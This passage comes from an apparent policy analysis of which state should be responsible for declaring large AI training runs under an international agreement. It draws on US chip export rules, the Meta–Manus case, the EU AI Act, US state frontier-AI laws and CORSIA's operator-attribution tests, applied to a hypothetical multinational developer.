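The first American rules on advanced AI chips, of 7 October 2022, mainly restricted shipments to China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere could still buy them. A year later BIS issued new rules to "close loopholes", as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports. An exporter now needs a licence even for a shipment to an unrestricted country if the recipient is "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Iran. In the regulation, BIS gives the example of a cloud provider headquartered in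 China that operates elsewhere. A Federal Register correction, BIS (2024), added "wherever located" to a related provision.

Under the headquarters test, ByteDance's registration in the Cayman Islands is irrelevant. If ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, its subsidiary in Singapore needs the same licence as a company in China.

The test places the example firm's parent in State B, where its managers sit. This result is sensible, and officials can reach it without asking who controls the firm's finances, which they would have to ask under Article 9 of the draft articles on diplomatic protection. The laboratory is headquartered in State C and its ultimate parent in State B, so the American rule covers the laboratory if either state is restricted. An agreement that copied the whole phrase would make both states responsible for the run. To make only State B responsible, it would have to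 keep only the words about the ultimate parent.

Moving a headquarters is also easier than falsifying a registration. A firm can relocate its senior managers in a few weeks, and if its board meets in another country, there is doubt about where the firm is managed, as there is in tax law.

### Who owns half of it

The US Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* reports about 3,400 entries in 2025, 1,100 of them Chinese. Before September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company did not automatically cover its subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule, issued that month, extended them to any foreign company in which listed companies own 50% or more.

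National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that exporters must add listed companies' stakes together, so stakes of 30% and 20% are enough to trigger the rule, and must trace ownership down through each layer of subsidiaries. A listed company that appoints most of the directors but owns only 40% of the shares does not trigger the rule, because control does not count. If several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

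The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. China's Commerce Ministry called it "extremely egregious", and on 30 October 2025 the two governments reached a wider trade deal in South Korea. BIS then suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. In return, China suspended restrictions on rare earths and magnets that it had announced on 9 October, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). The Chinese restrictions used a similar test, treating a subsidiary like its listed owner if the owner held 50% or more.

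The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. That day BIS published an extension through 10 January 2027, according to *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), a client note from the law firm Dechert. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary is not restricted merely because a listed company owns half of it. The separate headquarters test for chips still applies. BIS has not withdrawn the Affiliates Rule, so it will return in January unless BIS acts again. A declaration duty could hardly rest on an ownership rule that two parties suspend and restore as they bargain over minerals.

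Without the list, the 50% rule is only an ownership threshold. Applied to the example firm, it makes State F responsible for the run, because a holding company there owns exactly half of the parent. This is a poor result, since the holding company does not control the parent and so cannot order anyone to hand over the training code. If a single shareholder in another state owns the other half, that state qualifies too. Adding stakes together makes the problem worse, because an agreement would have to choose between the owners' states, while an exporter only needs to know that two owners together hold at least 50%.

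### What a foreign employee sees

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, someone who shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that employee's country. Even a conversation or a look at the equipment can count as a deemed export. US citizens, permanent residents and people granted asylum by the United States do not count as foreign. The regulations also treat the release of American technology abroad to a citizen of a third country as a deemed re-export to that country.

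BIS assigns each employee to one country, the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. For military technology, the State Department applies its own rules and counts every country whose citizenship the employee holds or has ever held. An Iranian engineer who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian under the BIS rules, but as both Iranian and Canadian under the State Department's.

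American chip rules also limit what "U.S. persons" may do to support certain chip production in restricted countries, so an American engineer remains under those rules when working abroad.

If the laboratory in State C employs people from fifteen countries, a rule based on staff nationality would make fifteen states responsible for its training run. The number could change during the run whenever the laboratory hired someone or an engineer took a new citizenship. Most of these states would have no power over the laboratory, and an engineer with a State G passport has no right to give State G the employer's code.

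The deemed-export rule would also matter for inspections under an AI agreement. The reports under MIRI's Article IV include all the training code. If a state's export controls cover that code, a developer who shows it to an international inspector exports it to the inspector's country. The agreement would need a clause permitting this, or a developer might have to break export law to comply with it.

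### Chips that the user never imports

All these rules restrict the transfer of items such as chips or code. A developer that rents computers receives neither. The chips stay in a data centre, in Malaysia for example, while the customer sends in data and takes away a trained model. BIS used to advise that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that companies headquartered in China could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

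In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres.

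Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is the best-known supplier. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that it provides computing power to Chinese companies from South-East Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion that it diverted chips to China, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether companies sent servers on to other destinations. The alleged diversion is a separate matter from renting out chips that stay where they are.

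Nobody has published a reliable count of such training runs. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. That claim is weaker evidence for training abroad, because smugglers could have brought the chips into China.

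### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States changed its position in November 2026. BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around its chip controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

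A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies already covered by the 2023 rule. Those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under an arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the speeds assumed for the example firm, that many chips would take about four years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so any foreign data centre that completes such a run for a Chinese developer within a year is far above the threshold.

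Several features make the rule hard to avoid:

- Linked data centres that share work count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so splitting the computation between them does not help.
- Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers an intermediary that trains a model for a restricted company.
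- If a data centre will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.
- The operator of chips already installed abroad needs a licence before it starts to serve such a customer. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get one.

Data centres can still run recommendation systems for restricted companies if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could presumably keep using American chips abroad to select TikTok videos, but a data centre would need a licence to train ByteDance's language models above the threshold.

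The same rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report that names each party's ultimate parent. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence rules.

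WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers to cloud computing. The House of Representatives passed the bill but it has not become law, so a court might strike down parts of the rule. American policy on the chips also changes quickly. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) eased the licensing policy for sales of some of them to China.

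If State B were China and all the example firm's rented computers used American chips, the operators in States C, D and E would need American licences, although State E has joined no AI agreement. The firm would be renting about 10,500 chips in each of States D and E, 14 times the threshold, and about 2,300 in State C, three times the threshold. The United States claims this authority because it regards the chips as subject to its law after export. European governments rejected a similar claim in the Siberian pipeline dispute.

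### Manus and the Chinese claim

China also claims authority over technology that has left its territory. Its Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, covers transfers of controlled items out of the country and the supply of such items by Chinese citizens and companies to foreigners. The second provision resembles the American deemed-export rule, but it depends on the supplier's nationality as well as the recipient's.

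The hardest test of the Chinese position so far is Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research or booking travel with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Manus launched in March 2025, and Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, soon led a $75 million investment. The company then closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff, and its parent re-incorporated in Singapore (China Money Network, *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules*, 2026). On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

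By then Manus's registration, headquarters and core team were all in Singapore, and Meta had promised that no Chinese investors would remain. Manus was no longer a Chinese company under the American headquarters test, but Beijing still reviewed the purchase. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reports that the inquiry concerned Chinese laws on export controls and technology transfer. *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* (The Decoder) reports that the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China in March 2026.

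On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw. Artvoice's *Manus Was Meta's $2 Billion AI Deal And China Just Killed It* (2026) notes that the agency's statement was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The Tech Portal's *China rejects Meta’s $2Bn acquisition of AI startup Manus after security review* (2026) reports that officials relied on the company's origins, its early development in China and its intellectual property. This explanation is plausible, but the agency has not confirmed it. The order supports the general point, since Beijing could call the purchase of a Singaporean company "foreign investment" only if it regarded the company or some of its assets as still Chinese.

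Meta had already bought Manus, so it had to undo the deal. In August 2026, Manus told its users that it would return to independent operation and delete some users' data from the period since the purchase, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, called the outcome a rare unwinding of a high-profile international technology deal.

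China's claim is no more unusual than the American one, since both governments think a firm should not escape their controls by moving. The United States claims authority over an American chip in a Malaysian data centre, and China claimed authority over technology developed in Beijing and later held by a Singaporean company. The American claim is easier to check because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes its tests and thresholds. China's order was one sentence long, and an outsider cannot tell from it which technology counted as Chinese or for how long it would have remained so.

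If an AI agreement used the origin of the technology as its link, State C would answer for the example firm's run, because the staff designed it there. But most models build on earlier work. If the laboratory had started from a model that another team trained in State G, State G could make the same claim that China made over Manus. The link would also last indefinitely unless the agreement set an end date.

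### Restricting a firm and answering for it

Governments already decide where a company belongs for the purposes of export control, but their tests work partly because nobody has to agree on the result. American investors could treat Manus as Singaporean while Beijing treated it as Chinese, and each acted on its own view. Using the same tests to decide which state must declare a company's training runs could leave a run undeclared. If Manus had been about to start a run above the threshold, China could have declined to file by pointing to the headquarters in Singapore, and Singapore could have declined by pointing to the Chinese origin of the technology.

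Overlapping claims make export controls stronger, because if two states restrict the same machine, the buyer must satisfy both. A rule that covers too many companies makes some exporters apply for licences unnecessarily, but BIS can grant them. Export rules can therefore safely cover a company based on the location of its headquarters or its ultimate parent's, and add an ownership test. In a declaration duty, however, each alternative test added makes another state responsible and makes duplicate or missing reports more likely.

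Governments also have less reason to claim a company under a declaration duty than under export controls. A government that claims a company under export controls gains the power to block transactions, and it answers to no other government if the company misbehaves. A responsible state mostly takes on paperwork and may face sanctions if the developer lies. Beijing claimed Manus when it could stop a sale, but it might not have agreed to answer for whatever Manus trained in Singapore. State B might likewise claim the example firm when a foreign buyer appears, then call it a State C business when a declaration is due.

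Export controls also leave most of the fact-finding to the seller. BIS can block a sale to a developer without knowing its training plans, but a responsible state has to obtain them. As under the tax rules, State B can obtain them through the managers, but State F and the states that issued the engineers' passports cannot.

For most firms, the headquarters of the ultimate parent is therefore the only one of these links that could identify a responsible state. The parties would have to agree on what counts as a headquarters and on the date used to determine where it is, and they would need somebody to settle disputes within days. A government applying its own export rules needs none of this because it can follow its own interpretation of them.

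The American customer checks may be more useful to an agreement than the test they serve. A data centre operator in State D that has to identify its customer's ultimate parent could pass the name to the international body, which could then ask State B for the declaration. The same might work in State E, where the agreement has no force, if the United States shared what its licence applicants told it, but only as long as operators there wanted American chips.

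## Who must file under existing AI laws

Several governments already require AI developers to file documents, and each has had to define which ones must file. In the European Union, the duty depends on selling the model there. A reporting rule that the United States proposed in 2024 depended mainly on where a company was formed, and three American states cover anyone who trains a large enough model. Filings under these rules don't go to an international body, but the rules show how each way of linking a developer to a government works for real companies.

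### Selling a model in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. A developer registered in the Cayman Islands, managed from Beijing and using computers in Malaysia comes under the Act once it offers its model in the EU.

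Article 52 of the EU AI Act is the closest provision in force to a duty to declare training runs. If a model's training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, which roughly means a risk to the EU as a whole. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they can usually estimate the total before training begins, and the Commission expects them to do so. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as carrying systemic risk on its own initiative.

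The duty may not apply during a training run. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that it is not yet a provider at that stage. However, Article 52 also covers models that have yet to reach the threshold, which would make little sense if nothing were due until the first sale. Even so, a developer that has honestly not decided whether to sell the model has a fair case for waiting.

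The Act makes the Commission the recipient of notifications, so a developer that sells in all 27 member states does not have to notify each one. An international AI agreement with a central body could avoid duplicate filings in the same way. Its parties would still have to decide which of the states where a developer sells answers for a missing or false filing.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the Commission why. Developers of open-source models do not need a representative unless the model carries systemic risk.

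A representative in State G would be more useful than the example firm's registered office in State A. But the representative can be a law firm that has never seen the training code, and it can hand over only what the developer supplies. Having a representative gives a government someone to question but no power over the engineers.

The Commission's main leverage is access to the European market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and as a last resort it can order the model off the market. These penalties work even if the developer has no staff or property in Europe, but they work less well if it can do without European customers.

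### Which company counts as the provider

Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If the example firm sells its model under the parent's name, the parent is the provider, even though the laboratory in State C did all the work. This test is easier to apply than the undefined "conducted" in MIRI's Article IV, because the name on the product is public.

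However, the group chooses that name, so it can also choose which of its companies files. The EU can tolerate this because the same sales bring either company under its rules. If an AI agreement made the provider's state of incorporation responsible, the group could move responsibility from State C to State A by changing the name.

The EU definition of a provider does not treat a corporate group as a single provider. Other parts of the EU rules do take account of groups. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office supervises an AI system if the same provider "or a group company" built the underlying model. The legislators could have included similar wording in the definition of a provider.

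The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who the provider is in less obvious cases. They do not bind anyone, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Three of their answers matter for a multinational:

- If several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the one that coordinates the project, or the consortium itself.
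- A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.
- If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution, a firm that nevertheless builds the model into a product for Europeans counts as the model's provider.

A customer in State G would therefore become a provider only after using about 0.67×10^26 FLOP to modify the example firm's model. Customers rarely know how much computation the original model used. When they don't, and the model has systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, which is one-twentieth of the customer's true threshold here.

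The rule on excluded markets is the harshest of the three. The firm in State G would have to document a training run that it never saw, while the developer would have no obligations to the EU. A declaration duty modeled on this rule would fall on the company least able to meet it.

### The first requests for information

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Andreas Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

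One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests to the press but did not name the companies. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, reports that Chinese companies were among them and that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

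The requests were probably binding, although Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a provider need not answer a simple request about an AI system. For general-purpose models, however, Article 91 requires the provider or its representative to supply what the Commission asks for, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not.

The Commission did not need Beijing's agreement to question Chinese developers. This is an advantage of the market link, since the regulator of a large market can obtain information about runs in countries that would never join an agreement. A file from a developer abroad is still hard to check. The Commission can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, but it has no officers who can enter a data centre in Malaysia and compare the logs with the stated total.

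### The American rule on covered persons

In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the US Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024).

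The rule would have required a "covered U.S. person" to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have filed notices every quarter and included runs planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions on topics such as security, model ownership and safety tests, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed its thresholds for models and computing clusters, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year.

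This timetable is much closer to what a declaration agreement needs than the yearly nuclear and tax reports. A developer that planned a run three months ahead would always have had to report it before it began. But a run that a developer both decided on and started between two quarterly dates could have gone unreported for almost three months, or most of the example firm's 100-day run.

The proposal defined a covered US person as any of the following:

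- a US citizen or permanent resident
- an entity organised under American law, "including foreign branches"
- an individual located in the United States

For companies, the test is where they are incorporated, so an American company would have had to report a run by its own office in London. The definition does not mention foreign subsidiaries, which BIS could have included by using the phrase "owned or controlled" from the American embargo rules. The natural reading is therefore that a British subsidiary of an American group was outside the rule, unless the parent itself conducted the run.

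The definition also has a gap within the United States. A company formed abroad would not have been a covered person merely because its researchers worked in California. Those researchers would have been covered as individuals, but an employee probably does not "conduct" the employer's training run. If the United States were State B in the example, the rule would have covered the managers but not their company.

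President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule only as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The United States therefore has no federal rule of this kind requiring developers to report training runs.

### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

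The same executive order called for reports on foreign developers that rented American computers. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell the government, within 15 days, about a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do the same through the provider.

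This proposal reached developers that were not covered US persons. A foreign company with no US office would have appeared in a US report because it rented chips from a US supplier. The government's link to the company was the supplier, which BIS could question and fine.

The weakness was that a supplier may not be able to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one for the public, and it cannot see what the customer does in other suppliers' data centres.

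BIS had not finalised the cloud rule when Trump revoked the order. Its November 2026 export rule includes customer checks for some data centres abroad, but its purpose is to restrict access to chips.

BIS's September proposal would also have required covered US persons to report large computing clusters. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 at the precision commonly used for training, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach it. None of the example firm's data centres is that large.

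### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, individual states now impose the reporting duties. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315.

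| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Written link to the state | None | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly there | Similar words, but only in the section on disclosure statements |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
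| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", a person who trains or starts to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order (DLA Piper, 2025). Developers are covered whether or not they sell the models they train. Firms that only host other companies' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a data centre operator has nothing to file.

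California's law does not expressly limit its reach to developers with a connection to the state, but New York's does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect New York's law in court, because the US Constitution restricts how far one state may burden trade with the others. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* treats the Illinois wording as a limit on the whole law, although it appears in only one section.

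The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Without this rule, a group could avoid most of the law's requirements by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. The example firm's laboratory has no revenue, but its parent's revenue counts, wherever the parent is incorporated. If the State F holding company's half ownership of the parent doesn't give it control, its other revenue doesn't count.

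The laws count a company's affiliates only when measuring its revenue. The affiliates do not have to file, and the laws do not add up the computation that different affiliates use on different models. Counting affiliates' revenue creates no conflict with other governments, because it only affects how much a company already covered by the law must do.

The laws are harder to apply when several companies work on one model. All three count both the original training and later modifications toward the model's total computation. But in California and New York, the developer must also be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to reach the threshold. If three unrelated companies each performed a third of a run and passed on the checkpoint, each could argue that it had not used enough itself. Illinois omits those words, so the company that takes the model past 10^26 FLOP has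 a weaker argument that it need not file.

Shareholdings are more useful in the ownership statements than in the export rules. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer in a privately held group must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and one in a publicly traded group must list owners of at least 50%. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same thresholds. State F's holding company would be listed in either case, but this would not make State F responsible for anything. An international declaration could include the same list.

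In New York and Illinois, a large developer must have a current statement before it develops a model even partly in the state, and can be penalized 1,000 dollars a day for not having one. The statement describes the company and its owners. None of the three laws requires a developer to give notice of a particular training run before it starts. The developer publishes a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others.

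### Public services in China

China also ties filing to offering a service to the public. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Earlier rules, which set out the filing procedure, give the provider ten working days from the start of the service to file.

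The measures cover services offered to people in mainland China, including foreign services, and the regulator can have technical steps taken against a foreign service that violates them. They expressly exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Beijing laboratory that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP only for its own use, or only for customers abroad, would not have to file anything under them.

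### Models that stay inside the firm

A developer can gain a great deal from a model it never sells, for example by using it to write software or to help develop the next model. The model can also be stolen as soon as it exists. A duty based on sales therefore misses some of the training runs that other governments most want to know about.

The AI Act only partly addresses models that a company uses internally and does not release. According to its preamble, the Act's duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An insurer that used its own unreleased model to decide European claims would not qualify for this exception. It is much less clear whether an unreleased model that helps to train a commercial one is "essential" to the commercial product. A developer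 would argue that it is not, because its engineers could have done the work without it.

It is also difficult to tell whether the Act covers a limited release. In May 2026 The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that European authorities had very little insight into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had supplied only to selected technology partners and security companies. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access. Supplying one company in the EU could be enough to place a model on the market, but the Act would not apply if all the partners were elsewhere. The Commission also had no power to enforce the rules at that time.

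The three American state laws handle internal use better because they cover developers from the start of training. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This summary contains much less information than a declaration with code and a FLOP total, and it may arrive after the run has ended. But the laws show that a legislature can cover unsold models by defining the developer as the person who trains them.

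### The filing laws applied to the example firm

If State G copies the AI Act and the firm intends to sell the model there, the firm must notify State G once it knows that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP. The notification covers the whole 2×10^26 FLOP, including State E's share, because the threshold applies to the model's total. State G thus learns about a run that took place entirely in other countries, and can exclude the model if the firm does not cooperate.

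In the example, State G is the only market. A real developer sells in dozens of countries, and a market test would make all of them responsible. If the firm kept the model for itself, no state would be responsible. The test also depends on a decision the firm can postpone until the run is over.

If the parties instead copied New York's words about models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, several states would qualify at once. State C would qualify because the staff develop the model there, and State G because the firm deploys it there. State D has a plausible claim because almost half of the training takes place on its territory. If the model went unsold, States C and D would still be candidates, which improves on the market test, but the wording does not rank them.

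### Person-based and cloud-based reports together

The two American proposals of 2024 would have complemented each other. If every party adopted both, the person-based rule would require each company incorporated in a party to declare its own runs, and the cloud-based rule would require each party's data centres to report training by foreign customers. The table shows how much of the run each rule would reveal, assuming that the laboratory conducts the run and that all data centre operators are local companies.

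| Location of the laboratory and computers | Person-based rule | Cloud-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in State C, computers in C, D and E | 2×10^26 FLOP, from State C | 0.9×10^26, from State D |
| Laboratory in State C, all computers in E | 2×10^26, from State C | Nothing |
| Laboratory re-formed in State E, computers in C, D and E | Nothing | 1.1×10^26, from States C and D |
| Laboratory and all computers in State E | Nothing | Nothing |

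Each rule misses two of the four cases, and together they miss one. When the laboratory moves to State E, the data centre in State D must still report it as a foreign customer, and the data centre in State C must now report it too. For this reporting to work, the cloud-based rule would need a threshold well below 10^26 FLOP, since each operator sees only its own share of the computation.

The drawback is that the data centre's compute is reported twice in the first case. If the international body added the two figures, it would record 2.9×10^26 FLOP, almost 50% more than the true total. A shared reference number would prevent this by showing that the data centre's figure is part of the developer's total. The double report would then have some value, because a false declaration would have to match another company's records. If a cloud report had no matching declaration, the body would know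 that somebody had failed to file.

Neither rule covers the last case, except in two situations. A rule worded like the American proposal could require a cloud company from State D to report if the data centre in State E were its foreign branch. A market rule in State G would require a notification if the firm sold the model there. A model trained entirely in State E by local companies and kept for the firm's own use would remain undeclared.

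## Systems that assign each international operator to one state

Aviation, space law, deep-sea mining and banking also deal with companies that several states could claim. Each field has its own way of choosing one state or handling more than one.

### Airlines under CORSIA

CORSIA is a scheme under which airlines report the carbon dioxide from their international flights and offset part of it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted the rules in 2018. An airline can be a company of one state, lease aircraft registered in a second and fly between dozens of others, but it reports to a single government.

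ICAO's *Annex 16 Environmental Protection Volume IV* (2023) first identifies the operator of each flight. An airline's flight plan usually contains an ICAO designator, a three-letter code such as BAW for British Airways, and the operator is the airline that holds that code. If the flight plan has only the aircraft's registration mark, the operator is the company whose air operator certificate (a licence for commercial flights) lists the aircraft. If neither method works, the aircraft's owner counts as the operator. Every flight therefore has somebody who must report it, whereas MIRI leaves "conducted" undefined, so there may be nobody who must report a training run.

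Three tests, in a fixed order, then assign the operator to a state:

1. If the operator has an ICAO designator, it belongs to the state that requested the code from ICAO.
2. If it has no designator but holds an air operator certificate, it belongs to the state that issued the certificate.
3. If it has neither, it belongs to the state where it is registered as a legal person.

A later test applies only if the earlier ones don't settle the matter. If an airline's code comes from one state and its registration is in another, the airline is assigned only to the state its code comes from.

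CORSIA's tests apply to the company that operates the flights, not to its parent. International Airlines Group, which owns British Airways and Iberia, is registered in Spain and has its head office in London, but it flies no aircraft, so CORSIA assigns it to neither country. British Airways reports to the United Kingdom and Iberia to Spain.

An airline may report together with a subsidiary airline only if it wholly owns the subsidiary, both are registered in the same state and that state approves, so a foreign subsidiary always reports separately. Operators that emit 10,000 tonnes a year or less are exempt, so a group with three airlines in three states, each emitting 9,000 tonnes, would have nothing to report. An AI agreement would have the same gap if it counted FLOP by company instead of by training run.

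An airline that moves to another state without forming a new company stays assigned to the old state until the next three-year compliance period begins, so the change can take up to three years. A state may also let another state handle its paperwork under a bilateral agreement, but it may not delegate enforcement. An AI agreement could let small states delegate paperwork in the same way, though they would still have to answer for their developers.

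The scheme has assigned most large airlines without much trouble. ICAO's *CORSIA Aeroplane Operator to State Attributions* (2023) lists 653 operators from 132 states, compared with 617 from 142 states in June 2021. Even the third test has some use, since the 2024 edition assigns TAG Aviation Asia to China by place of registration. But ICAO depends on each state to send its own list, and the 2023 edition marks several states, including Afghanistan, that had not sent the latest information. The lists also do not show whether the airlines' emissions figures are accurate.

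National laws don't always preserve the order of the tests. Britain's *Air Navigation (Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation) Order 2021* (2021) does so by applying the second test only to an operator "without an ICAO Designator". The South African regulations in acts.co.za's *Civil Aviation Act, 2009* (2009) join the tests with "or", and the first requires only that the operator have a designator. Read literally, they assign every airline in the world that has a designator to South Africa. Nobody is likely to apply the rule that way, but a similar drafting error in an AI law could cause a dispute.

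CORSIA works largely because airlines needed these codes and certificates anyway. AI developers have no equivalent, so an agreement would have to create a developer number and decide which state may issue it. ICAO's definition of the state that requests a code refers to an operator "over which it has jurisdiction". "Jurisdiction" is still vague, but a government settles its meaning once, when it applies for the code, rather than before each flight.

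### Satellites and their launching states

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space. The "appropriate State" must authorise and continually supervise each company's activities. The treaty does not define "appropriate", so it could mean the state where the company is incorporated, the state it launches from or the state where its controllers are based.

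The United Nations Registration Convention of 1975 is more precise about who can register a satellite. It defines four kinds of launching state:

- a state that launches the object
- a state that procures the launch
- a state from whose territory the object is launched
- a state from whose facility it is launched

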